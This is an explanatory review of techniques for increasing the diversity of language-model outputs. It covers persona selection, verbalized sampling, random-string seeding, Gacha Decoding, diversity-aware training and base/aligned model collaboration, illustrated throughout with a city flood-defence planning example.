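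The evidence that more varied personas produce more varied answers is encouraging but not strong. Across 14 persona sets, the correlation between the spread of the personas and the spread of the answers was 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Task (90% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.78) and 0.55 on Infinity-Chat (0.12 to 0.81). Six comparisons changed only the objective, from coverage to dispersion, and in all six the answers spread out more on both benchmarks.

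The loose link isn't surprising. A harpsichord maker and a goalkeeper have very different descriptions, but neither has much to do with rivers, so the model may propose a floodwall as either one. The distances also don't show whether the personas would make the same mistakes.

Choosing personas for coverage did no better than choosing them at random on most measures of the answers, probably because a random draw already picks the common kinds of persona. Moon and colleagues conclude that the set that best represents a population does not necessarily give the widest range of ideas. For an office with only five slots that wants options, dispersion is the better objective.

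### Evolving the code that writes personas

Generic personas may differ in ways that don't matter for the decision. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decision instead. Its generator program takes a short description of a situation and a few *axes*, such as trust in engineered defences and willingness to move house. It has a model place each persona on every axis, then expand each placement into a full description.

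The researchers improved this program with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and versions are kept based on automatic scores. Each candidate program wrote 25 personas for each situation in a batch. A model then answered a questionnaire as each persona on a five-point scale, and the average answer on each axis gave the persona's position. Six scores, including coverage, the smallest distance between two personas and the size of the largest empty region, measured how well the 25 positions filled the space. Coverage here refers to the space of possible positions, so a rare combination of views counts as much as a common one. Moon and colleagues instead measure coverage of the members of a pool, which gives crowded regions more weight.

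On ten questionnaires kept out of the search, the best program scored 0.82 for coverage. Random draws from a collection of 100,000 personas based on US demographics scored 0.73, and a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to improve for diversity scored 0.65. Personas that consisted only of a name scored 0.44. The program also worked when the researchers ran it with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Qwen 3.5 27B instead of Gemma 3 27B.

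These scores partly measure how well the model follows instructions, because the program assigns each persona a position on an axis and the questionnaire then measures the same axis. The comparison with 1,000 real people on a standard personality test is more convincing. A hundred evolved personas spanned 62.9% of the range of the human answers, compared with 54.1% for the next best method, and 98% of them stayed within that range. This suggests that better descriptions can reduce the persona collapse that Xiao and colleagues found, though the studies used different models.

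Paglieri and colleagues also tested the personas on open-ended text. In a scenario where a distracted driver had damaged their car, personas from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative, while some of the evolved personas got angry. For the flood district, the other methods could produce five versions of a reasonable resident, while the evolved personas could include one who refuses to sell. But the researchers didn't test whether the personas propose different solutions to a problem.

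The search took about three days on specialised hardware and 25 million calls to Gemma, but it happens only once, and the resulting program takes little compute to run. An office would still have to name the axes or have a model suggest them. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a similar search for simulated users who test AI agents, in which the list of behavioural axes can also evolve.

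### Letting the model pick its own persona

The approach that takes the least work needs no pool of personas. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Hivemind*, have the model choose and describe a random persona, then answer as that persona. They call this *meta-persona anchoring*, and they also change how the software samples tokens. At each step, it applies top-p at the normal temperature of 1 to remove unlikely tokens, then raises the temperature to 4 or more for those that remain.

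Top-p has to be applied before the temperature because extreme temperatures would otherwise fill the draft with wrong tokens. In the earlier example, top-p at 0.9 left only the floodwall and the wetland, at 74% and 20%, and a temperature of 4 would then give them 58% and 42%. In the rest of the draft, where one token is clearly right, top-p keeps only that token and the temperature has no effect. The drawback is that top-p also removes the buyout.

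A persona can bring back a scheme that the cutoff removed. Under the housing-officer prompt from the previous section, the probabilities are 51% for the buyout, 36% for the floodwall and 13% for the wetland, so all three survive the cutoff. A temperature of 4 then makes the surviving schemes nearly even, at 38%, 35% and 27%.

Fu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested five open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on Infinity-Chat, with 50 answers per prompt. Both changes together reduced the average similarity from about 0.85 to about 0.65, but neither change alone brought it below 0.7. Raising the temperature to 4 achieved almost all of the gain from temperature. GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of answers generated at that temperature above 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with about 7 at the highest temperatures.

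The persona descriptions differed from one another much more than the answers did. Moon and colleagues found the same loose link between persona and answer. The similarity score also covers the whole answer, so some of the drop may come from the personas' different voices. Each run chooses its persona independently, so two of five runs can choose nearly the same one. An office could have the model describe fifty personas, use dispersion to pick five, and then ask for plans.

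## Lists, random seeds and randomised planning as ways to vary one model's proposals

A persona varies a plan indirectly, by changing who the model writes as. The planning office can also vary the ideas directly, by having one model write several plans in a single reply or by choosing among ideas at random before drafting starts. These methods don't need access to the weights, and most don't need a temperature setting, which users can't change on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 when the model reasons before answering.

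### Asking for a list

An office that wants 20 plans can ask four times for a list of five instead of opening 20 conversations. The model writes each plan in a list with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. In the earlier example, the model proposed barriers with a probability of 0.9% after post-training, so the office would need about 109 separate drafts to see them once. If the model knows only four schemes and lists four without a repeat, the first list includes barriers.

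Separate lists can still repeat each other. If every list starts with a floodwall and then a wetland, four lists may contain few more ideas than one. That favours long lists, but a long list eventually runs out of good ideas. Geng and colleagues tried lengths from 8 to 256 answers on many open models and settled on 32 for chat answers and image captions, and 8 for stories.

Even eight stories seems to be too many for one reply. Only 19% of the stories Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in lists met the quality bar, compared with 80% of those it wrote one at a time. A flood plan is closer in length to a story than to a chat answer, so the office would probably do better to ask for a list of one-line schemes and then have the model write up each one in a new conversation. This fits what Deng and colleagues found when their model listed titles first.

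### Asking for probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model to give a probability with each item in its list. The office would ask for five flood plans and the probability of each. They argue that a collapsed model gives its most likely reply to any prompt. Asked for one joke, it gives the stock joke, but its most likely reply to a request for several jokes with probabilities resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining text. They attribute the collapse to raters who prefer familiar text. The office can also ask only for plans below a probability ceiling, such as 1%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, variety increased as the ceiling was lowered.

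Measured with embeddings, the method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as separate requests did. A plain list supplied most of that gain, because adding probabilities beat the list by only 6% to 20%. In *Verbalized Sampling*, 30 people per task also rated how different pairs of outputs were:

| Rated difference (1 = very similar, 4 = very dissimilar) | Separate requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
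| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes the probabilities hardly mattered, while for stories the plain list did nothing and the probabilities helped.

Later comparisons are less favourable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that it did about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to questions with many right answers, the plain list covered 93% of the right answers and verbalized sampling covered 87%. With Llama 8B, verbalized sampling did slightly better. *Creative Priming* (2026) found that verbalized sampling gave more variety than its own method, in which a model trained for the purpose writes creative cues to go with the prompt, but lowered quality. A judge scored GPT-5.4's answers at 85.2 with verbalized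 sampling and 89.7 with plain requests. Using both methods together gave the best combined scores on all four models tested.

The stated probabilities are not a reliable guide to the model's real odds. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tries several correction prompts, including one stating that the model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target. Geng and colleagues discarded the probabilities and kept the answers, and an office should probably do the same, because drawing a plan according to the stated probabilities could produce the floodwall again.

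### Random strings

If a model can describe a distribution of answers but can't sample from it, giving it a source of randomness may help. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) have the model write a random string and then use the string to work out its choice.

Suppose the model numbers five schemes from 0 to 4 and writes the string "q7Kx". Computers store these characters as the codes 113, 55, 75 and 120, which add up to 363. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, so the model writes up scheme 3. Another run produces a different string and probably a different scheme.

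The string doesn't have to be very random. Let d be the distance between the distribution of one character's remainder and an even spread (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). If there are M schemes, M is prime and the n characters are independent, the distance of the final choice from an even spread is at most

(√(M − 1) / 2) × (2d)ⁿ

Suppose each character has a 40% chance of leaving the remainder 0, instead of 20%, and the other four remainders share the rest equally. Then d is 0.2, and with five schemes and ten characters the bound is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. Misaki and Akiba also prove a bound for strings whose characters depend on one another, using a more elaborate calculation than adding up codes.

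In a test of choices with fixed odds, GPT-4o was asked to answer heads 30% of the time and tails 70%. Its error score was exactly that of a model that always answers tails. With the string, the error fell by 92%. On *NoveltyBench*, a set of open-ended requests, DeepSeek-R1 gave 4.70 distinct answers out of eight when the prompt asked only for diversity and 6.19 with the string, which also raised the quality-weighted score. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 gave 5.57 distinct answers.

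DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shows where the gain came from. For most requests, it listed some options and used the string once to pick one. For creative requests, it more often built a template and used different parts of the string to fill in different elements. The method can fail in models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, which make mistakes in the arithmetic, and in models that look only at the first character. Misaki and Akiba say it doesn't help when a question has one correct answer. A string could therefore be used to choose between a wetland and a buyout, but it shouldn't be used to choose the design storm.

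Geng and colleagues found that seed prompting raised the variety of Claude Opus 4.8's chat answers only from 1.84 to 2.89. They supplied the string themselves instead of letting the model write it. This may explain part of the weak result, because in Misaki and Akiba's own tests a supplied string also helped, but less when the odds were uneven.

### Choosing the idea before writing

*Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) samples in two stages to avoid writing the full answer at a high temperature. The model first writes a short *intent*, such as a few keywords, at a higher temperature, then writes the full answer from the prompt and the intent at a lower one.

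With the invented numbers from the discussion of temperature, a 500-token draft at a temperature of 1.5 would contain about 45 wrong tokens. A ten-token intent at the same temperature would contain fewer than one, and the model could then write the plan at a safe temperature. But the intent still comes from the model's own probabilities, so barriers would appear in only 3.3% of intents.

The best evidence is from programming, where tests can check each answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B on 182 competition problems. When the model wrote its intents as comments in the code, at least one of ten attempts was right on 55 problems, compared with 48 for the ordinary prompt. With a single attempt, it solved 30 problems, compared with 34 for the ordinary prompt. The best temperatures were 0.73 for the intents and 0.60 for the code, neither especially high.

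That trade is only worthwhile if somebody can recognise the right answer, and the researchers say the method needs a reliable checker for reasoning tasks. A council can't check a floodwall proposal by running it. For open-ended chat, where several answers are acceptable, Geng and colleagues found that two-stage sampling raised GPT-OSS-120B's variety score from 2.62 to 3.42, while lists reached 10.27.

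### Gacha Decoding

Geng and colleagues combine these ideas in a method called Gacha Decoding. The model lists the options, and a random number generator outside the model chooses among them.

The office would send its flood brief to a small program that runs the model. The program first has the model list up to four decisions that the brief leaves open, phrased as questions without answers, starting with those that depend least on the others. The questions might be where the scheme should act, what the main measure should be, who has to put up with disruption, and how the city should stage the work.

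The model then lists at least 24 different answers to the opening question, and the random number generator picks one with equal probability. Suppose it picks "in the homes". The program gives the model this pick and the next question, and the model lists measures that fit homes, such as buying out the lowest street, raising floors or fitting flood-proof doors. If the pick had been "upstream", the model would have answered the same question with wetlands and reservoirs.

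After the last decision, the model lists eight overall approaches to the plan, and the generator picks one of those too. In a fresh call, the model then writes the plan, given the brief, all the picks and an instruction to drop any pick that conflicts with the brief.

If C₁ to C₄ are the lists of options and C₅ is the list of approaches, the chance of any particular path is

1/|C₁| × 1/|C₂| × 1/|C₃| × 1/|C₄| × 1/|C₅|

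where |C| is the length of a list. With four lists of 24 and one of 8, there are about 2.7 million paths, though many of them lead to much the same plan. A smaller version with two decisions shows how far this moves the odds:

| Where the scheme acts | Measures the model lists |
| --- | --- |
| Riverbank | Floodwall, removable barriers, earth bank |
| Upstream | Wetland, reservoir, paying farmers to let fields flood |
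| Streets and drains | Bigger pumps, storage tanks, porous paving |
| Homes | Buyout, raised floors, flood-proof doors |

Each of the 12 measures has a probability of one in four times one in three, or 8.3%. The floodwall's probability falls from 74% to this level, and the barriers' rises from 0.9%. Five drafts would contain 4.2 different schemes on average, compared with 1.9 from plain sampling. But equal probabilities make no use of the model's information about which schemes work, so porous paving would also get one draft in twelve, even if it can do little against a river in flood.

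### How much variety it gives

Geng and colleagues compared the methods by computing a Vendi score over the answers that passed their quality gate. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8 with 256 answers to each prompt:

| Method | Chat | Stories | Images | Chat answers that passed the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 11.84 | 10.03 | 79.5% |
| List | 7.87 | 5.65 | 6.78 | 88.7% |
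| Random personas | 5.54 | 8.37 | 4.63 | 93.8% |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.10 | 6.91 | 3.58 | 95.4% |
| Seed prompting | 2.89 | 6.14 | 4.07 | 97.7% |
| Direct sampling | 1.84 | 5.53 | 2.98 | 94.8% |

On chat, Gacha Decoding gave 7.1 times as much variety as direct sampling. About 23 of its answers were as varied as 256 from persona prompting, and about 55 were as varied as 256 from lists.

Those ratios don't account for the computation each answer takes. A chat answer from Gacha Decoding needs seven calls to the model if the program plans the decisions afresh each time, so 55 answers take 385 calls. Lists of 32 produce 256 answers in eight calls, although the model writes far more text in each call. For an office that wants five plans, the extra calls hardly matter.

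The last column matters more to an office with only five slots. About a fifth of Gacha's chat answers failed the gate, compared with a twentieth of the direct ones. On GPT-OSS-120B, more than a third failed. On stories, though, 98% of Opus 4.8's Gacha answers passed, compared with 80% from direct sampling. An office using Gacha for plans should draft more than five and have someone throw out the bad ones.

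The advantage also grew with the number of answers. A set of five can't score more than 5, so the office shouldn't expect anything like a sevenfold gain.

The story prompt named the attributes that the researchers later used to score variety. The other methods received the same attributes, but Gacha Decoding turns some of them into separate random choices, which probably gives it an advantage on that test. The chat prompt asked only for diverse, high-quality responses, so I'd normally consider the chat result fairer, but it relies on embeddings of whole answers.

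Gacha Decoding also did best on the finished pictures and, in a small trial, on the shapes of designed proteins, so its gain isn't limited to wording.

Lists did better than every earlier method on chat and images, which contradicts the finding in *Verbalized Sampling*. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because they tuned the list length and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, while earlier work collected about 8 to 32. Results for personas depend more on the model and task. Personas beat lists for stories on Opus 4.8, but on GPT-5.5 they scored only 3.22 on chat, against 7.19 for lists.

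A persona makes one random choice for the whole answer, and that choice may have little to do with rivers. Gacha Decoding makes several random choices, all about the plan. The personas in this comparison were picked at random from a collection of fictional Americans, so choosing personas that differ widely from one another, as Moon and colleagues recommend, might narrow the gap between the two methods.

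### Which parts of the method matter

Geng and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and ran Opus 4.8 again, with 128 answers per prompt:

| Version | Chat | Stories | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 10.61 | 10.08 | 8.21 |
| The model picks from its own list | 5.34 | 6.75 | 5.46 |
| The model names one option without a list | 5.73 | 7.50 | 5.50 |
| One list of complete plans, with a random pick | 7.61 | 8.20 | 7.54 |
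| Separate decisions that ignore earlier picks | 7.96 | 8.40 | 8.09 |

Letting the model choose from its own list halved the variety on chat, because it favoured options near the middle. An office that asks a model to list ten schemes should therefore roll a die to choose one, rather than ask the model to choose at random. Making later options depend on earlier picks helped on chat and stories but added almost nothing on images.

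High temperature produced much less variety than Gacha Decoding. On GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the extreme settings scored 3.46 on chat, compared with 10.08 for the full Gacha Decoding method. Gacha Decoding also kept nearly all of its variety under *greedy decoding*, in which the software always takes the most likely token. Its chat score on the same model fell only from 10.08 to 9.62, while the score for lists fell from 7.62 to 4.71. Personas lost no variety, since their randomness also comes from outside the model.

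### Variety as a matter of following instructions

Geng and colleagues argue from these results that a model can produce variety by following instructions. It doesn't need to spread its probabilities over many plans if it can list distinct options on request, keep them consistent with earlier picks and write up whichever one a random draw selects. Post-training improves those abilities even as it concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer plans.

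They tested this on five Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes. The models that followed instructions better gave less varied outputs with direct sampling on chat and images, but more varied outputs with Gacha Decoding on all three tasks. The pattern is less clear across developers. With 128 chat answers each, GPT-5.5 scored 8.24 and the open GPT-OSS-120B scored 10.08, though each model had its own quality bar.

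Random selection can't pick an option that the model never lists. If no list includes paying households for damage and leaving the river alone, that plan has a probability of zero. Random selection also can't vary a decision that the model never names. If the model doesn't name the design storm as a decision, every plan will keep the same old rainfall figure, and if it does, the figure will be chosen at random.

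### Training a model to vary

Developers can also train a model to keep its own answers varied. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier judges which of them mean the same thing. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

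Suppose five drafts contain three floodwalls with a quality reward of 1.0 each, a wetland with 0.8 and a buyout with 0.6. Each floodwall differs from only two of the four other drafts, so its reward is halved to 0.5. The wetland and the buyout differ from all the others and keep their full rewards. Training now favours the wetland, until wetlands become common and their reward falls too. A strange but useless plan gets almost nothing, because its quality reward is near zero.

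The balance point is easy to calculate if we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A scheme with quality reward r and probability q earns r(1 − q) on average, and training settles when every scheme still in use earns the same amount. With rewards of 1.0 for floodwalls, 0.8 for wetlands, 0.6 for buyouts and 0.4 for barriers, the model ends up proposing floodwalls 49% of the time, wetlands 36%, buyouts 15% and barriers never. Ordinary training without the penalty would end with the model proposing floodwalls every time.

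Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 user requests and compared DARLING with training for quality alone:

| Model and training | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, before | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B, before | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
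| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING raised quality along with variety, which the researchers attributed to wider exploration during training. Before DARLING, the 70-billion-parameter model recommended Amazon all four times to someone shopping for a leather wallet. Afterwards it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with different reasons each time.

Other training methods aim to give users variety on demand. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) is a post-training method meant to make a model cover a whole distribution of answers and to let the prompt steer it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds special tokens during reinforcement learning, each of which stands for a different mode of answering. *PRISM* (2026) trains a similar control and uses it to keep a model exploring different solutions in mathematics and programming. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) needs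 no new training and puts some of the pretrained layers back into the finished model. This gave more varied correct answers in three model families, including when the prompt used verbalized sampling.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) put a short description of the topic, field, action and people involved in front of each pretraining document, so the model learns to write a description and then a text that fits it. In post-training, the example answers also have descriptions, but the model is not trained to produce them. It learns to write a good answer to a given description without changing how it chooses descriptions. In the flood example, the schemes would keep their original odds of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

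Across the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, Springer and colleagues found that larger base models told more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models told less varied ones. Asking for several stories at once, with an instruction to vary them, narrowed the gap but did not close it. Their own method lost about a sixth as much variety as ordinary fine-tuning. On stories, a model trained this way closed roughly 85% of the gap with its base model. It had only 2.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but the results improved with size. The descriptions that the method relies on must be present from pretraining onwards, so only a developer that pretrains its own model can use it. An office with a finished model would have to use the base model itself to get that much variety.

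## Base models as proposers alongside aligned models

An office that drafts with the base model gets each proposal with the probability it had before post-training. In the running example, this raises the share of drafts that propose removable barriers from 0.9% to 10%. However, the base model's drafts are hard to turn into plans a council can read.

A base model continues text. Given the prompt "Write five plans to reduce flooding in the riverside district", it may add a second essay question and a deadline, because such lines often appear on homework sheets. It does better when the prompt looks like the start of a document that would contain the answer, such as a consultant's report that breaks off at the heading "Recommended scheme". Even then, it may invent a survey or go on to write an appendix. If the prompt reads like a residents' forum, the model may produce a post blaming the flooding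 on the people in the caravan park, since some forum posts do this and no later training has discouraged it.

The wide range comes from the same habit. Li, Shi and colleagues find that models trained with RLHF get worse at predicting the next words in arbitrary documents. They suggest that RLHF models keep long answers coherent by following implicit blueprints, which concentrate probability on phrases that recur across many answers. In flood plans, those phrases might introduce a phased programme or a chapter on community engagement. A base model has no such blueprint, so its drafts vary in structure as well as in the scheme they propose.

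### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions of each. They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers per model. The aligned models favoured 7, and Meta's Instruct version gave it most of the time. The base models came much closer to an even spread, though they also gave 7 most often.

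For the 8-billion-parameter models, West and Potts raised each aligned model's temperature until its next token was at least as unpredictable as the base model's. The aligned models' answers were still less evenly distributed than the base models', because much of the added randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, some of the large aligned models produced a more even spread than the base model by avoiding repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models and zero for the aligned models. An office would prefer the aligned models' behaviour, since it doesn't want a list that proposes the same floodwall three times.

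The games were rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek in which the model picks one of several hiding places. The opponent could see the model's probabilities for its next move and always played against the likeliest one. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
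| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Best aligned version | −25.4 | −21.3 | −13.0 | 6.2 |
| Worst aligned version | −40.1 | −50.1 | −55.2 | −38.0 |

These tasks reward unpredictability for its own sake, and an office can get it from dice, as in Gacha Decoding. Geng and colleagues also mention that even base models tend to pick 37 when asked for a number between 1 and 100.

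The poetry test is closer to planning. West and Potts collected five four-line poems on each of four everyday topics from each of three models, the 70-billion-parameter base model and two aligned versions of it. People compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate rounds, for a total of 720 comparisons. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic, but its median poem ranked 10.5th out of 15 on preference. Preference rankings correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness rankings and −0.08 with originality rankings. If those raters are typical, training on people's preferences will tend to remove what makes the base model's poems unusual.

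Four contests are a very small sample. But each winner is the best of five attempts, and a council that will build only one scheme also cares more about the best draft than the average one.

### How much of the variety is usable

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, drew ten answers per request from the base and aligned versions of Llama-3-8B. The base model gave 8.13 distinct answers on average and the aligned model 2.58. However, an automatic scoring model rated the base model's answers much lower in quality, at 1.28 compared with 7.62 for the aligned model's.

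The base model can lose its lead in variety once quality is also taken into account, as it did in the programming test by Shypula and colleagues. An aligned model may also put several options into one long answer where a base model would spread them over several short ones, and comparing answers with one another would not count the variety within each answer.

In the Olmo 3 experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, the base model was right far less often than the finished Think model on a single attempt at school mathematics problems, but given 16 attempts, each of the models solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once. The base model could solve most of the problems, but not reliably. Its eight or nine correct answers out of 16 amounted to 1.7 distinct ones, while the finished models' fifteen amounted to between 1.3 and 1.6, so little of its extra variety was among the correct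 answers. A flood plan probably allows more variety among good answers than a mathematics problem does, but there is no answer key for sorting the good drafts from the bad.

### Drafting with the base model and filtering with the aligned one

The simplest pipeline puts the aligned model in charge of that sorting:

1. The office writes the opening of a planning report and has the base model complete it many times.
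2. The aligned model reads each draft and discards the unusable ones.
3. The council sees the survivors.

Variety can disappear again at the filtering step. Suppose the filter keeps each draft with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), the factor by which post-training multiplied each scheme's probability. It keeps every floodwall, 37% of the wetlands, 14% of the buyouts and 5% of the barriers. Starting from the base model's 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the remaining drafts are 74% floodwalls, 20% wetlands, 5% buyouts and 0.9% barriers. These are the aligned model's probabilities, so drafting with the base model has added no variety.

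A filter that only looks for faults does better. Suppose it rejects drafts that break off, contradict themselves or ignore the budget, and a third of the drafts for each scheme pass. The drafts that pass then have the same mix of schemes as the base model's output, and the office needs about 30 drafts on average for one usable barrier plan, compared with 109 from the aligned model. If the office wants to rank drafts by overall quality, it can group them by scheme first and take the best from each group.

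### Rewriting the drafts

The aligned model can repair a weak draft instead of discarding it. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) used this method to produce training data. Given three examples, the base model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote a new item. An aligned model then improved each item separately, with instructions to keep its concept.

The base model's 1,000 maths problems had an average embedding similarity of 0.313, compared with 0.421 for the aligned version's. When asked for 500 messages of the kind posted to twenty online newsgroups, the base model covered 19 of the groups at a temperature of 0.7, and the aligned model covered 14 at a temperature of 1.0. (A caption in the paper gives the aligned model 60%, which would be 12 groups.)

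The rewriting left the distribution of similarities almost unchanged. In the paper's one worked example, the base model wrote a problem and answered it wrongly, and the aligned model clarified the wording and corrected the reasoning but kept the problem. When Zhu and colleagues also used the aligned model to write the first drafts, rewriting again changed the average similarity very little. Rewriting therefore doesn't add variety that the first drafts lacked.

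They also trained a small model on each set of maths problems and tested it on GSM8K. It scored 29.8% when a base model had drafted the problems and an aligned model had rewritten them, and 25.4% when the aligned model had done both steps. With GPT-4o as the editor, the scores were 35.8% and 30.8%. So the gain came partly from adding a second step and partly from using a base model for the first.

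The editor may reduce variety more in flood plans than in school maths problems. Maths problems vary largely in their stories, and an editor can fix the arithmetic without changing the story. In a flood plan, it might treat an unusual scheme as a mistake. If its instructions ask for realism, it could turn a plan to buy out the lowest street into a plan for a floodwall with a small fund for relocation. The office can catch this by recording each draft's scheme before and after the rewrite and rejecting any rewrite that changed it.

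Zhu and colleagues also compared the base model's drafts with those from different ways of prompting GPT-4o. On emails, the base model's drafts were less alike than those from any prompting method, although asking for several emails in one reply came close (0.350 against 0.363). On maths problems, personas did about as well as the base model (0.308 against 0.313). The researchers attributed the personas' result more to incidental detail in the stories than to different content.

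### Framing the task with the aligned model

The aligned model can also run first, turning the city's brief into a document for the base model to continue. The document sets out the site, the budget and the legal limits, then stops partway through the sentence that names the scheme. The base model completes that sentence and writes the argument for the scheme.

The frame can limit the variety of a base model's proposals. For example, an introduction that mentions "the height of the defences" rules out the buyout. Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, writing questions about the output of computer programs, the base model copied phrases from its three examples, and its questions were more alike than the aligned model's (0.468 against 0.389).

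The closest tested version is Nudging, in which the base model writes and the aligned model occasionally inserts a token to guide it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a small fraction of tokens from the aligned model can bring a base model's performance on a task close to the aligned model's. They also used Nudging as one of the baselines for their own method.

### Alternating token by token

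Their method, BACo, runs both models at once and picks one of them to write each token, with switches only between words. In the version that did best, the rules are:

1. If the aligned model's likeliest next token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model gives no token a probability above a threshold γ, the base model writes.
3. Otherwise, the aligned model writes.

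Suppose γ is 0.5 and the draft has reached "the main defence should be a". The base model's most likely option, the floodwall, has a probability of only 40%. This is below γ, so the base model chooses the next word, and barriers keep their 10% chance. The aligned model writes at the many positions where the base model is nearly certain of the next word. Unlike a higher temperature, this rule adds variety only where the text could reasonably go several ways, but it is no better at distinguishing a choice of scheme from a choice of wording. With a higher γ, the base model writes more of the text.

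Wang and colleagues plotted quality against variety for each method at a range of settings and measured the area under the curve, so a large area means that a method combines the two well. Averaged over three kinds of open-ended task, the areas were:

| Method | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- |
| Base model alone | 0.098 |
| Aligned model alone | 0.186 |
| Nudging | 0.261 |
| BACo | 0.403 |

Wang and colleagues also measured each method's share of the frontier, the combinations of quality and variety that no other method beat. The aligned model alone, run at different temperatures, supplied 39% and BACo 33%. When variety was measured by meaning, BACo supplied 41% and the aligned model 29%. They attribute the aligned model's overall lead to high temperatures, which produce long, poor text that counts as varied in its wording.

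Four expert raters preferred BACo's sets of answers for variety on 79% of the requests in NoveltyBench and 64% of those in a collection of real chats, though they agreed only loosely about variety. They also rated BACo's answers higher on quality, which is surprising because the automatic scores were nearly equal.

Replacing the base model with a second aligned model from the Llama family cut the area on NoveltyBench from 0.474 to 0.014, worse than one aligned model alone. The gain therefore depends on having a base model in the pair. Choosing between the two models at random reached 0.451, but most of its variety was in the wording.

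The base model contributes most at the start of an answer and less as the text grows, probably because the accumulated text makes the next word easier to predict. In a flood plan, for example, the base model might choose the scheme and the aligned model might do most of the costing. In a repetition test on a 70-billion-parameter model, at matched quality, only 15% of BACo's results had a similarity below 0.6. That was more than the 5% and 8% for two sampling methods, but most of BACo's answers were still much alike.

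A high γ also makes answers stop early because one of the models ends the text too soon, but a program can detect short drafts and restart them. Wang and colleagues say that BACo needs content filters and that they designed it for open-ended writing, not for high-stakes or safety-critical uses. Choosing a flood defence is both high-stakes and safety-critical, so an office should use the method only for ideas that engineers will check.

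### Getting hold of a base model

All of these experiments used base models from open families, Llama and Olmo, whose developers publish both the base and aligned versions. Developers of the strongest closed models rarely offer customers the base version, and some open releases include only the aligned model. West and Potts write that their results are not a reason to make large, untested base models generally available.

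How much this matters depends on how a pipeline joins the two models. BACo's best version needs the base model's token probabilities and requires each model to be able to continue the other's text, which rules out most closed models. Filtering and rewriting need only finished drafts, so an office can take a base model from one developer and an editor from another. Zhu and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter base model and GPT-4o as the editor. The resulting data was more useful on all four of their training tasks than data from GPT-4o alone under any of the prompting methods.

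### Why the two versions are not independent

Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so a base model and its aligned version were trained on the same pretraining text. Wang and colleagues' method relies on earlier findings that the two make largely the same next-token predictions. Their shared preference for 7, for example, came from pretraining, and post-training exaggerated it.

An aligned model can inherit a factual error from its base model in the same way. If raters can't tell an outdated rainfall figure from a current one, both get the same reward, and post-training leaves their relative odds unchanged.

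Suppose two models each draft a plan that needs ten figures. On eight of them the pretraining text is reliable, and each model errs 5% of the time. On the other two the text is mostly out of date, and each model errs 80% of the time. Overall, each model is wrong on 20% of the figures. Both are wrong on the same figure 13% of the time, nearly always on those two figures, even though neither model sees the other's draft. If their errors were independent, the rate would be 4%.

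The base model's more varied samples can still help to find outdated figures. If 16 base drafts give two different design storms, the pretraining text probably contains both, and someone should look up the right one. An aligned model might give the same figure all 16 times. But a majority among the base drafts shows only which figure is more common in the text, and even a figure that every draft gives may be outdated.

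For the same reason, the aligned descendant is a poor filter for the base model's facts.

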